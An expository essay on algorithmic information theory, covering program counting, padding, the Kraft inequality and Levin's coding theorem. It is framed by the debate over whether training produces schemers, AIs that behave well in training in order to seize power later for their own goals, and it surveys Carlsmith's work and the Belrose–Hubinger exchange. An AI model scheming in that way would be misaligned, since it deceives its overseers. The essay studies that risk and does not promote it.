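# Counting programs and the coding theorem: why outputs with many programs are simple outputs

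## Programs, universal machines and the length of the shortest program

Algorithmic information theory measures how much information an object contains by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Its results on how many programs produce the same output are relevant to a dispute about whether training will produce schemers, which are trained AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. Some researchers argue that it probably will, because schemers are the more numerous kind of model, but whether they are more numerous depends on what one counts.

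Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, counts goals, but concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not very well-defined and seems infinite, so he uses "count" loosely to mean some measure over that space. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the counting argument entirely. One could instead count input-output behaviours, the programs that generate them, or the settings of a network's weights. These totals can differ because many programs can produce the same behaviour. Counting programs has a well-developed mathematical theory.

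### Functions and programs

A function assigns an output to every input, and a program is a text that specifies how to compute a function. For example, one function assigns to each whole number n the sum 1 + 2 + ... + n. One program for it starts at zero and adds the numbers up to n one after another. Another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both return 5,050 for n = 100, and they agree for every other n, so they compute the same function and can't be told apart by their inputs and outputs alone. They differ in their text and in the work they do. For n = 100, the first performs a hundred additions, while the second performs one addition, one multiplication and one halving.

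A function can have infinitely many programs. Bédard (2025) notes in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the successor function, which takes n to n + 1, appears infinitely often in a systematic list of all programs. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes this function. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computation finishes. For any computation, we can write a program that first runs it and then, if it finishes, returns n + 1. This program computes the successor function exactly when the computation halts, so the algorithm would tell us whether it halts, and no algorithm can do that for every computation. The number of programs of a given length that compute a given function is definite, but there is therefore no general method for finding it by inspecting the programs.

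Most of the theory deals with the simpler case of a program that takes no input, prints a finite string of bits and stops. This case also covers functions with finitely many possible inputs, since listing such a function's outputs in a fixed order gives a finite string.

### A machine that runs every program

The usual model of a computer in this field is the Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule has the form "in this state, on this symbol, perform this action and go into that state", where the action is to write a symbol or move one cell. When no rule applies, the machine halts.

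Each machine has a finite list of rules, so one can write the list in bits, put all valid lists in order, and number the machines T1, T2, T3 and so on. A universal machine U takes as input a machine's number i and some data y, reconstructs the rules of Ti, and carries them out on y. U can therefore carry out any computation that the other machines can, and its computations differ only in the input bits, which are called the program. Python, Java and LISP are universal in the same sense.

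The number i and the data y arrive as one run of bits, so U has to find where i ends. A simple solution is to write as many 1s as i has bits, then a 0, then i itself. The string 101 becomes 1110101, where the three 1s before the first 0 give its length. This encoding uses 2n + 1 bits for a string of n bits. Encoding only the length this way, then writing the string itself, reduces the total to about n + 2 log2 n + 1 bits.

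Assigning probabilities to programs raises the same question of where a program ends. The natural weight for a program of n bits is 2^(-n), the chance that n flips of a fair coin produce it. If every bit string can be a program, the weights sum to infinity, because the 2^n strings of each length n contribute a total of 1 and there are infinitely many lengths. Even the programs for a single output x can have infinite total weight. Some machine ignores its data and always prints x, so on U, that machine's number followed by any bits is a program for x, and the weights of these programs sum to infinity.

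The remedy is a prefix-free machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. Bédard builds one by giving the machine a separate read-only program tape, which it can read only from left to right. A run counts as successful only if the machine halts with the head on the last bit of the program. If the machine halts after reading 0110, it never reads a fifth bit, so neither 01100 nor 01101 is a program.

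On such a machine the weights sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality: if l1, l2, l3, ... are the lengths of the strings in a prefix-free set, then

2^(-l1) + 2^(-l2) + 2^(-l3) + ... ≤ 1.

Each program can be read as the start of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The program 10, for example, covers the fractions that begin 0.10, which fill the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. This interval has length 1/4, or 2^(-2). In general, a program of l bits covers an interval of length 2^(-l). Two of these intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which never happens in a prefix-free set. Since the intervals for such a set all lie between 0 and 1 without overlapping, their lengths add up to at most 1. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} reaches this limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

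Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free set with exactly those lengths. We can build it by taking the lengths from shortest to longest and giving each one the leftmost free interval of the right size. For example, the lengths 2, 2 and 3 give 00, 01 and 100. The proof of the coding theorem uses this converse.

### Complexity, algorithmic probability and program counts

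Fix one universal prefix-free machine U. For a finite bit string x, define:

- the complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x;
- the program count N_n(x), the number of programs of exactly n bits that output x;
- the algorithmic probability m(x), the sum of 2^(-length) over all programs that output x.

Grouping the programs by length shows that m(x) is the sum of N_n(x) · 2^(-n) over all n. Equivalently, m(x) is the probability that U halts with output x when each program bit it reads is chosen by a fair coin flip. By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities sum to at most 1 over all strings x. The difference from 1 is the probability that U never halts.

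A toy machine with only four programs shows how the quantities are related. It is not universal, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Program | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | prints 11 |
| 10 | 1/4 | prints 00 |
| 110 | 1/8 | prints 11 |
| 111 | 1/8 | runs forever |

Here the string 11 has one program of one bit and one of three bits, so its shortest program has length K(11) = 1. The counts are N_1(11) = 1 and N_3(11) = 1, which give m(11) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. For the string 00, K(00) = 2 and m(00) = 1/4. The remaining probability, 1/8, is the chance that coin flips start a run that never ends.

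The shortest program for x contributes 2^(-K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(-K(x)) and may well be larger. In an example of Bédard's, a string has three programs of the minimal length and four that are one bit longer, and these seven programs give it a probability of 5 · 2^(-K(x)). By the coding theorem, the ratio of m(x) to 2^(-K(x)) stays below a fixed bound for all strings, even long ones with many programs.

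All these values depend on the choice of U. The invariance theorem states that replacing U with another universal prefix-free machine of the same kind changes K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two machines but not on x.

### Three strings of a million bits

A program that prints a million zeros can consist of an instruction to print 0 repeatedly and the number of repetitions. One million takes 20 bits in binary, and marking where the number ends brings this to just under 30. The instruction has a fixed length c that depends on U but not on the number of zeros, so K is at most about 30 + c. For two million zeros, the program would grow by about one bit. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) puts the complexity of a string of n zeros at the order of log n, and lower for some special lengths. One million is such a length because it equals 10 to the sixth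 power, so a program can store 10 and 6 and calculate the number from them.

A short program can also produce the first million binary digits of pi, although they look incompressible because they are about as evenly spread as coin flips, whether counted singly or in blocks. The program could, for instance, use the series 4(1 - 1/3 + 1/5 - 1/7 + ...), together with the same 30 bits or so that specify how many digits to print. Its fixed part is longer than for the zeros, but K is again of the order of log n. The series would need something like 2^1,000,000 terms to get a million binary digits right, but this doesn't affect K, which depends only on the program's length and not on its running time.

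A million actual coin flips almost certainly have no such shortcut. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. Of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, the share with a program more than k bits shorter than the sequence itself is therefore less than 2^(-k). With k = 20, fewer than one sequence in a million has a program shorter than 999,980 bits. But some program always contains the whole sequence, preceded by its length so that the machine stops reading at the right point. This gives K(x) ≤ n + K(n) + c' for every string x of n bits, where c' is again a constant. The complexity of the flips is therefore very probably close to a million.

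Strings of the same length can differ in complexity, but a fair coin produces them all with the same probability. A million zeros has probability 2^(-1,000,000), like any other sequence of that length. Solomonoff's idea, as Bédard tells it, was to replace the proverbial monkey at a typewriter with a monkey at a computer, so that the random bits are run as a program. If the instruction for printing zeros takes 100 bits on U and specifying their number takes 30 more, the chance of getting a million zeros is at least 2^(-130), which is far greater than the chance of getting a typical irregular sequence of the same length.

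### Why no one can compute K

No algorithm takes an arbitrary string x and returns K(x). Suppose one did. Then a program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one with complexity greater than some number B. This program consists of fixed parts plus the number B, which takes about 2 log2 B + 1 bits in the simple code described above. If the fixed parts come to 1,000 bits, take B = 2,000. The program is then about 1,023 bits long, yet it prints a string that supposedly has no program of 2,000 bits or fewer. This is a version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described in fewer than twenty words" seems to describe that number in fewer than twenty words.

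One can compute upper bounds on K(x) by running the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on, so that a program that never halts does not hold up the rest. Whenever a program halts with output x, its length is an upper bound on K(x). The best bound so far can only go down, and after a finite time it equals K(x). In general, nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet halt and print x. The same procedure approximates m(x) and N_n(x) from below as it finds more programs for x.

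The length of a compressed file, plus the length of the program that unpacks it, gives a quicker upper bound on K. Grünwald and Vitányi note that for many compressors this bound is close to K for most strings of interest. It can be far too high for the digits of pi, which a short program can generate, because a compressor such as gzip relies on repetitions and would save little.

Lower bounds for particular strings are out of reach in a stronger sense. Chaitin proved that for any formal system of mathematics there is a constant k0 such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > k0" for any string x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. Bédard illustrates this with a made-up figure of 5,000 bits for the standard axioms of set theory. The great majority of 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000, but the axioms could not prove it for any of them.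 Any lower bound on complexity has to be a statement about most strings, as it was for the coin flips.

### Origins

Ray Solomonoff (1960, 1964), Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) arrived at the idea independently. Solomonoff wanted a general theory of induction, Kolmogorov wanted a measure of information that did not rely on probability, and Chaitin wanted to define randomness for individual sequences. Their early versions did not require programs to be prefix-free, so Solomonoff's sum over all the programs for a string had the infinite total described above.

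Leonid Levin and Chaitin introduced the prefix-free version of complexity in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), Chaitin defined complexity using "self-delimiting" programs and showed that it then has exactly the formal properties of entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For a string of n bits, the older and newer complexities differ by at most a constant multiple of log n, which is small for a string of a million coin flips. The weights of all programs have a finite sum only under the newer definition, and this makes it possible to define the probability that a random program prints x.

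## Why a short program brings many longer ones with it

A program that prints x can be padded with extra bits that have no effect on the output. Each padding bit can be 0 or 1, so adding j of them gives 2^j programs that all print x. A string with a short program therefore has many longer programs too, and the shorter its shortest program is, the more padding fits at any given total length.

### Padding on a prefix-free machine

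On a prefix-free machine U, one cannot simply write extra bits after a program p, because the longer text would not be a valid program. U has to read the padding and then ignore it. Since U is universal, it can simulate a machine G that does this. The padded program has four parts:

1. a fixed instruction of r bits that makes U simulate G;
2. the number of bits that follow the instruction, in a code that shows where the number ends;
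3. the program p, which is k bits long;
4. the padding, which can be any bits at all.

G reads the number, runs p to get x, reads on until it has read the stated number of bits, and then prints x and halts. If the first two parts take c bits together, a program of n bits has n - k - c bits left for padding, so

N_n(x) ≥ 2^(n-k-c).

Suppose the shortest program for x has 100 bits, the shortest for y has 120, and we count programs of 1,000 bits. If the instruction takes 50 bits, 950 bits follow it. The number 950 has 10 binary digits and takes 21 bits in the simple code described earlier, so c is 50 + 21 = 71. This leaves 829 bits of padding for x and 809 for y. Padding alone yields 2^829 programs for x and 2^809 for y, a ratio of 2^20, or about a million to one. Since c is the same for both strings, it cancels out of the ratio. The choice of 1,000 bits hardly matters either. At 2,000 bits,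 the padding grows to 1,827 and 1,807 bits, and the ratio is still 2^20.

One could instead mark the end of the padding with a fixed pattern of bits, but then the padding must not contain that pattern. A random string of 1,000 bits almost certainly contains any given 5-bit pattern, so a 5-bit marker would rule out nearly all possible padding of that length. A given 20-bit pattern appears in fewer than one such string in a thousand. To leave most padding usable, the marker's length therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the padding's length, much as the number in the second part does.

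So far the count includes only the padded copies of one program for each string. In principle, y could have enough other 1,000-bit programs, unrelated to its shortest one, to reduce the ratio or reverse it. An exact formula also requires a bound on the number of these other programs.

### The exact count at a fixed length

Such a formula appears in the work of Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. Let K(x,n) be the length of the shortest program that prints x and the number n as a pair. Then, on a suitable universal prefix-free machine,

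N_n(x) = 2^(n-K(x,n)) up to a constant factor,

once n is large enough to leave room for the fixed parts of a padded program. A suitable machine is one that can simulate any other machine after reading a fixed instruction. Some other universal machines accept only programs of even length, for example, and on these the count is zero at every odd n.

The lower bound comes from padding a shortest program for the pair (x,n), which takes slightly fewer bits than a number followed by p. G uses this program to obtain both x, the string to print, and n, the length at which to stop reading. This leaves n - K(x,n) bits for padding, minus a constant.

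For the upper bound, suppose a fair coin flip determines each program bit. U then reads exactly n bits and prints x with probability N_n(x) · 2^(-n). A second machine, which works like U but also prints the program's length, prints the pair (x,n) with the same probability. U simulates this machine whenever the coin flips begin with a certain fixed instruction, so U prints the pair with at least a constant fraction of that probability. Therefore N_n(x) · 2^(-n) is at most a constant times m(x,n), the algorithmic probability of the pair. By the coding theorem, m(x,n) is at most a constant times 2^(-K(x,n)).

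The formula contains K(x,n) rather than K(x) because a program that halts after exactly n bits must in effect specify n. This makes valid programs rare. Gács shows that the number of n-bit programs that halt, whatever they print, is 2^(n-K(n)) up to a constant factor. If K(n) is 20, only about one n-bit string in a million is such a program, give or take that factor. Dividing one count by the other gives the share of halting n-bit programs that print x:

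2^(K(n)-K(x,n)) up to a constant factor.

If x and n are unrelated, K(x,n) is close to K(x) + K(n), and the share is close to 2^(-K(x)). For two strings x and y that are both unrelated to n, this gives the ratio from the example, 2^(K(y)-K(x)), again up to a constant factor.

The result is different when n contains information about the string. Let x be the binary digits of n. A program that prints the digits of its own length needs almost no information beyond what it needs to stop in the right place, so K(x,n) exceeds K(n) by at most a constant. So some fixed fraction of all halting n-bit programs print x, however large n is. For programs of about 1,000 bits the effect is limited, because specifying n takes at most 21 bits plus a constant. In the example, that could still cancel x's 20-bit lead if y encoded the number 1,000 and x did not.

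### When the machine knows the length

Padding needs no marking if the machine receives n in advance. Suppose a machine V receives n and a string of exactly n bits. V runs a universal prefix-free machine on the string from left to right, with n as additional data. When this run halts, V prints the output and ignores the remaining bits. Let K(x|n) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when n is available as data. Any bits can follow this program, so at least 2^(n-K(x|n)) strings of n bits make V print x, which is a share of at least 2^(-K(x|n)) of all n-bit strings.

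The shares for different outputs add up to at most 1. For a given n, one can also approximate them from below by running all n-bit strings in parallel and counting those that have printed x so far. Gács gives a version of the coding theorem that applies to any set of shares with these two properties, and it implies that K(x|n) is at most -log2 of the share plus a constant. The two bounds together give

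share of n-bit strings that print x = 2^(-K(x|n)) up to a constant factor.

If the strings in the example still need 100 and 120 bits when n is known, their shares are about 2^(-100) and 2^(-120) for every n above 120. The share of a string of n zeros now does not shrink as n grows, because its program needs no data other than n.

### Whether length weights count simplicity twice

The counts above treat programs of the same length equally. Algorithmic probability also gives each program a weight of 2^(-length), which favours short programs. In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Bushnaq (2025) asks whether simple outputs therefore get the same advantage twice, through the number of their programs and through the weights.

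Bushnaq's example is a forecast of a video feed of a whirlpool, encoded as a bit string. A 1,000-bit program predicts x1, and a 2,000-bit program predicts x2. Adding a line to the first program that stores an arbitrary string under the name DEADCODE, and never uses it, leaves the prediction unchanged. If marking the dead code takes g bits, the string can be 1,000-g bits long, which gives 2^(1,000-g) programs of 2,000 bits for x1. There is only one for x2, so x1 gets more weight even if programs aren't weighted by length. Bushnaq then proposes a different prior, which gives equal weight to all programs up to 10^90 bytes and exponentially falling weights only beyond that. He suspects that it would act almost exactly like Solomonoff's.

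Under a length limit, the longer program has 1,000 fewer bits left for dead code, so it has about 2^1,000 times fewer padded copies than the shorter one. One reader objected that any dead code added to the shorter program can also be added to the longer one, so the two effects cancel, but that is true only if programs can be any length.

Another reply is that the 2^1,000 copies add little under Solomonoff's weights. The original program for x1 contributes 2^(-1,000). The copies have 2,000 + g bits each and together contribute 2^(-1,000-g), so if g is 20, they add about one part in a million. If each copy encodes the amount of its padding, the codes for different amounts must form a prefix-free set, and by the Kraft inequality their weights sum to at most 1. Copies with every amount of padding can therefore at most double the original program's weight.

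So the prior does not count simplicity twice. Every program of n bits has the same weight, so the weighting cannot change the ratio between two outputs at that length. It only determines how much each length contributes to the total. In the example with 100 and 120 bits, the padded programs of 1,000 bits have a total weight of 2^(829-1,000) = 2^(-171) for x and 2^(-191) for y. The shortest programs have weights of 2^(-100) and 2^(-120). In both cases x has 2^20 times the weight of y, and the same is true of the sums. A steeper weighting, such as 4^(-length), would count simplicity twice. The shortest programs would then have weights of 2^(-200) and 2^(-240), a ratio of 2^40, and the padded programs would add almost nothing to the total.

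Bushnaq is also right that giving equal weight to all programs up to a length limit already favours short programs exponentially. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives a one-line argument for an upper bound on the number of programs of at most L bits that output x. Each such program adds at least 2^(-L) to m(x), so there are at most m(x) · 2^L of them, and by the coding theorem this is at most a constant times 2^(L-K(x)). Padding gives a lower bound that is smaller only by a constant factor and a factor of two for each bit used to mark the padding. Bushnaq's limit of 8 · 10^90 bits needs few marking bits because that number has a very short description, although most numbers that large take about 300 bits to specify. Even 300 bits would be small next to a difference of 1,000 bits between two predictions.

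The number of programs of at most n bits grows exponentially with n, so if a probability measure weights programs only by length, the weights must fall at least exponentially. This is a further reply to the old complaint that Solomonoff simply built a preference for short programs into his prior, although a measure that also distinguishes between programs of the same length could still give a particular long program a high weight. The weights can't fall much more slowly than the usual 2^(-length). Under the usual weights, all halping programs of n bits together have a weight of about 2^(-K(n)), which for typical n falls only slightly faster than 1/n. If the weights were 2^(-0.99 · length) instead, the total weight at each length would eventually grow with n, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

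### Fair coin flips and indifference

The weights of 2^(-length) can come from counting programs that all have equal weight. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, described several models of induction, one of which assigns prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them. Randall (2018), in *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, presents the same measure as a count of programs of a fixed size, in the limit as that size goes to infinity.

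Suppose we run the toy machine from the previous section on each of the eight 3-bit tapes. It prints 11 on the four tapes that begin with the program 0, and also on 110. It prints 00 on 100 and 101, which begin with the program 10, and it never halts on 111. The shares are 5/8 for 11, 2/8 for 00 and 1/8 for never halting, which are exactly their probabilities under the algorithmic distribution. On any prefix-free machine, a program of l bits is the beginning of 2^(n-l) of the 2^n tapes of n bits, a share of 2^(-l). The share of n-bit tapes that make the machine print x is therefore the sum of 2^(-length) over the programs for x that have at most n bits, and it approaches m(x) as n grows. This limit requires counting the tapes on which the machine leaves some bits unread. The share of n-bit strings that are programs for x in the strict sense, with every bit read, is about 2^(-K(x,n)) and shrinks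 towards zero.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that if counting were a good guide, neural networks should memorise their training data, since far more functions fit the data and fail elsewhere than fit the data and generalise. In the essay's comments in 2024, Nora Belrose, who co-wrote it, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued about whether the universal prior rests on indifference, meaning equal probabilities for possibilities that one has no reason to rank. Hubinger replied to the essay's argument that functions are the wrong things to count. He compared a program that needs only n bits with one that needs 2n bits for its core logic and m more to specify what it does on unseen inputs.

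Let n be 100 and m be 50. The second design allows up to 2^50 different behaviours and the first allows only one, so the second is ahead if we count behaviours. On tapes of 250 bits, the first program leaves 150 bits free and so occupies 2^150 tapes. The second design leaves 50 bits free, so all its behaviours together occupy 2^50 tapes. The first program is ahead by a factor of 2^100 if we count tapes, because that count includes the bits it ignores. Hubinger described this reversal as the difference between counting finite and infinite bit strings, but tapes of 250 bits are enough to produce it.

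Belrose objected that "indifference over infinite bitstrings" is a misnomer, because no normalised probability measure gives every infinite bit string the same probability. She argued that Hubinger was using a length-weighted measure, which makes substantive assumptions about what is likely. Hubinger answered that the usual derivation assumes only that each new bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the exponential weights follow from this.

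Her point about infinite strings needs a correction. Fair coin flips do give every infinite string the same probability, namely zero. No measure can give each of them the same positive probability. But giving every infinite string the same probability is not unique to fair flips, because a coin that lands heads two times out of three also gives each one probability zero. Hubinger makes the stronger assumption that the strings beginning with any given n bits have a total probability of 2^(-n). The length weights follow from this, as the toy machine shows, without separately assuming that short programs are more likely.

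Belrose replied that she knew the derivation, but that the strong bias towards short programs comes from the requirement that programs halt, which no algorithm can check in general. She allowed that the dispute might become one about terminology. The toy machine does not support her claim about halting. Discarding the tape on which the machine runs forever raises the shares of the two outputs from 5/8 and 2/8 to 5/7 and 2/7, but does not change their ratio. The program 0 has four times the weight of 110 because it leaves two bits of the tape unread. Halting matters only because the machine must stop reading at some point for a program to have a definite length.

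She has a better case when she says that the prior contains substantive assumptions. Her essay argues that indifference gives contradictory results depending on how one divides up the possibilities, and here one could just as well be indifferent between outputs. All strings of a million bits would then be equally probable, and simple ones would have no advantage. The philosopher Michael Huemer offers one reason to prefer the tape, which the essay's authors discuss but do not accept. He would apply indifference only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. The tape explains the output, so on his view indifference applies to the tape.

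Even then, someone has to choose the machine that reads the tape, since the same bits can produce different outputs on different machines. Hubinger acknowledged this and said that one should look for a machine whose prior would generalise well in practice, because machine learning is known to generalise well. Indifference may apply to the bits on the tape, but by his account the choice of machine depends on evidence about how trained networks behave.

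## Why many programs imply a short one: the coding theorem

Padding turns one short program into many long ones. The coding theorem shows the converse, that an output with many programs must also have a short one. This is much less obvious, because programs for the same output need not have anything in common. For instance, one program may sort a list by swapping neighbouring items until they are all in order, while another splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Without the theorem, it would seem possible that 2^880 programs of 1,000 bits print the same string, each by a different method, and that no shorter program prints it. The string's algorithmic probability would then be at least 2^880 · 2^(-1,000) = 2^(-120), although its complexity would be 1,000. If many strings were like this, we could infer little about an output's simplicity from the number of programs that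 print it.

The coding theorem rules out such strings if the gap between the two figures exceeds a constant that depends only on the machine. This is because only a few outputs can have so many programs, and picking one from a short list takes only a few bits.

### Naming an output by its place in a list

There are at most 2^1,000 programs of 1,000 bits, and each prints at most one string. Since 2^120 · 2^880 = 2^1,000, at most 2^120 strings can each have 2^880 or more of these programs. A computer can list these strings by running all 1,000-bit programs in parallel, keeping a tally for each output, and adding a string to the list when its tally reaches 2^880. Every such string eventually gets onto the list, and 120 bits are enough to specify its position.

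This gives each string on the list a short program, which consists of:

1. a fixed instruction for making such lists;
2. the number 1,000, which is the length of the programs to run;
3. the number 120, from which the machine works out the required tally, 2^(1,000-120);
4. the string's place in the list, written with exactly 120 bits.

The program builds the list up to the stated place, prints the string it finds there and halts. It doesn't need to find out whether the list is complete, which would require solving the halting problem. In the simple code from the first section, the number 1,000 takes 21 bits and the number 120 takes 15. The whole program therefore has 120 + 36 = 156 bits, plus the fixed instruction. In general, if at least 2^k programs of n bits print x, then

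K(x) ≤ n - k + 2 log2 n + 2 log2(n-k) + c,

where c is a constant and n is greater than k.

The short program finds x by running an enormous number of other programs rather than by computing it directly. Complexity does not depend on running time, so the proof still holds, but the slowness matters once we limit how long programs may run.

The extra 36 bits are a more immediate weakness, because they correspond to a factor of 2^36, or about 70 billion, in probability. The number of extra bits also grows without limit as programs get longer. In addition, the list covers programs of only one length, but a string's weight may be spread over many lengths.

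We can remove the number 1,000 by listing strings according to their total weight. The probabilities m(x) sum to at most 1, so at most 2^120 strings have a probability of 2^(-120) or more. A computer can run programs of all lengths in parallel, add up the weight it has found for each output, and list a string when its total exceeds 2^(-120). Specifying a string's place in this list again takes 120 bits, but the program still needs another 15 bits to specify the number 120, because there is a different list for each power of two.

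### Levin's proof

Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that even these 15 bits are unnecessary. His proof replaces the separate lists with a single set of codewords, short bit strings that stand for outputs. The version below is close to the one in Lang's *The Coding Theorem* (2025).

We run all programs of the universal machine U in parallel, as in the first section's procedure for approximating m(x) from below. For each string x, we keep a running total, adding 2^(-l) whenever a program of l bits halts with output x.

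Each time the total for x exceeds a new power of two, 2^(-k), we reserve a new codeword of k + 1 bits for x. If the total passes several powers of two at once, we reserve a codeword only for the largest of them. No codeword may be the beginning of another.

The toy machine from the first section has three programs that halt. Suppose they halt in the order 110, 10, 0.

| Program that halts | New running total | Largest power of two exceeded | New codeword |
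|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/8 for the string 11 | 1/16 | 00000 |
| 10 | 1/4 for the string 00 | 1/8 | 0001 |
| 0 | 5/8 for the string 11 | 1/2 | 01 |

The string 11 ends up with two codewords, one of five bits and one of two. The five-bit codeword was unnecessary, but when the procedure reserved it, there was no way to tell that another program would print 11. In general, the procedure cannot determine whether a string has reached its final total, so it keeps issuing shorter codewords as it finds more programs that print the string.

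#### Do the codewords fit?

By the Kraft inequality, codewords of the required lengths exist only if their weights sum to at most 1. Let 2^(-k) be the largest power of two that the total for x ever exceeds. The shortest codeword for x then has k + 1 bits. Any others have k + 2 bits, k + 3 bits and so on, with at most one of each length. The weights of all the codewords for x therefore add up to at most

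2^(-(k+1)) + 2^(-(k+2)) + 2^(-(k+3)) + ... = 2^(-k),

which is less than m(x). Adding this up over all strings gives less than the sum of all m(x), which is at most 1. So the lengths satisfy the inequality, even though many strings receive several codewords.

The earlier construction assigned codewords from the shortest to the longest, but here a request for a short codeword can arrive after requests for long ones, and a careless earlier choice could block it. Suppose the first two requests are for three bits each and the procedure gives out 000 and 100. A third request, for one bit, then cannot be met, because 0 is the beginning of one codeword and 1 is the beginning of the other. Yet the weights of the three requests total only 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 3/4.

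Chaitin avoids this by always assigning the leftmost free interval of the right size, and he credits N. J. Pippenger with the proof that this never fails. With this rule, the unused part of the line from 0 to 1 always consists of intervals whose lengths are different powers of two, with the smallest on the left. If none of them has room for a codeword of l bits, they are all shorter than 2^(-l), and because their lengths are different powers of two, they add up to less than 2^(-l). The new codeword would then bring the sum of the weights above 1, which is impossible by the calculation above.

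#### From codewords to programs

Let D be a machine that turns a codeword back into its string by repeating the whole procedure from the beginning. The procedure is deterministic, so it reserves the same codewords in the same order every time. When D reaches the codeword it was given, it prints the corresponding string and halts. D halts only on codewords, so it is a prefix-free machine, and U can simulate it after reading a fixed instruction of d bits.

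It remains to compare the length of the shortest codeword with m(x). The total for x exceeds 2^(-k) but never exceeds the next power of two, 2^(-k+1), so m(x) is at most 2 · 2^(-k). This means that k is at most -log2 m(x) + 1, and the codeword has at most -log2 m(x) + 2 bits. With the instruction for simulating D, we get

K(x) ≤ -log2 m(x) + 2 + d.

The opposite bound, -log2 m(x) ≤ K(x), holds because the shortest program is part of the sum m(x). Together they give the coding theorem:

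-log2 m(x) = K(x) + O(1).

Here O(1) stands for a quantity whose size stays below a fixed bound for all strings x.

In the example with 2^880 programs of 1,000 bits, the string gets a codeword of 1,002 bits when the first program halts. Once all of them have halted, the total is at least 2^(-120), so the string has a codeword of at most 122 bits and therefore a program of at most 122 + d bits. Unlike the 36 bits in the first proof, d would be the same if the programs had a million bits each.

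The proof works for any weights that a computer can approximate from below and that sum to at most 1, so it covers the shares of n-bit strings in the previous section. The constant then also includes the length of the procedure that approximates the weights.

*A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) obtains the same equation for programs that specify x indirectly, by describing a reversible rearrangement of all bit strings that leaves only x in place. The result holds for any group of reversible rearrangements in which an algorithm can construct one that leaves only x in place, for every x. It restates an earlier theorem by Trejo, Kreinovich and Longpré about shortest descriptions in terms of probability.

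### How large the constant is

The instruction for simulating D has to describe how to run all of U's programs in parallel, keep the totals and assign the codewords. Its length does not depend on x, so it may be negligible for strings with a complexity of a million bits, but it may dominate the bound for simple strings. If d is 1,000 and K(x) is 500, the theorem only implies that m(x) is at most 2^502, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Even a modest constant of 333 bits, about as much as 42 characters of ordinary text, allows m(x) to be more than 10^100 times as large as 2^(-K(x)).

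The size of the constant depends on the universal machine, and on some machines it is tiny. For example, a machine U' could read one bit and then run D on the rest of the program if the bit is 0, or U if it is 1. U' is universal because it can run any program for U with a 1 added to the front. It also has a program for x of at most -log2 m(x) + 3 bits, made of a 0 followed by a codeword for x.

Yet U' gives x no more weight than U does. Half of the random programs for U' run on U, which prints x with probability m(x). The other half run on D, which prints x with a smaller probability, because the total weight of the codewords for x is less than m(x). On U', each string's shortest program therefore accounts for at least one eighth of the string's weight.

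The constant can just as easily be large. For example, a machine could ignore the first 1,000 bits of its program and run U on the rest. Each program for U then becomes 2^1,000 programs, each 1,000 bits longer, because the ignored bits can be anything. Every output therefore keeps exactly the weight it had on U, but its shortest programs are 1,000 bits longer. The theorem still holds on this machine, with a constant of at least 1,000 bits.

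The theorem also depends on programs being prefix-free. Lang notes that for the older kind of complexity, in which programs do not have to mark their own end, it holds only up to a logarithmic term.

### What follows for the programs of one output

Let c be the constant for a given machine, so that m(x) is at most 2^c · 2^(-K(x)) for every x. A single shortest program for x then contributes at least a fraction 2^(-c) of m(x), the total weight of x. If c were 10, that fraction would be at least 1/1,024 for every string, whether its shortest program had a hundred bits or a billion.

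An output therefore also has at most 2^c shortest programs. Each contributes 2^(-K(x)) to m(x), so more than 2^c of them would push m(x) above its upper bound. By the same argument, at most 2^(c+j) programs for x are exactly j bits longer than the shortest. If c = 10, a string of complexity 500 has at most 1,024 programs of 500 bits and at most about a billion of 520 bits.

So an output with many unrelated programs must also have a shorter one. Suppose a million 500-bit programs, each with its own algorithm, print the same string. Their combined weight is about 2^(-480), so with c = 10 the string must have a program of about 490 bits or fewer. This program may simply be a codeword for the string plus the instructions for decoding it, rather than an improvement on any of the million algorithms.

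Different algorithms for the same output add to its weight, but they can't make up for a large difference in complexity. If the shortest program for x is c + 20 bits shorter than the shortest one for y, then x has at least 2^20 times the weight of y, no matter how many ways there are of producing y. Having many ways of producing y can make it more probable than x only if y is at most c bits more complex than x. The theorem sets no such limit on a set of different outputs, whose weights can add up to a large total even if each output is complex.

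### When programs have extra data

The theorem also holds if programs can use another string y as data. Let m(x|y) be the probability that U prints x when y is available and coin flips supply the program. Then

-log2 m(x|y) = K(x|y) + O(1),

with the same constant for all pairs of strings. The case where y is the program's length appeared in the previous section.

The proof is much the same. For each y, the procedure runs all programs with y as data and assigns a separate set of codewords. The decoder also receives y, so it can repeat the procedure. Because one decoder works for every y, the constant does not depend on y. Several publications had cited this result before Vitányi (2013), in *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity and universal probability*, pointed out that nobody had written a complete proof and supplied one.

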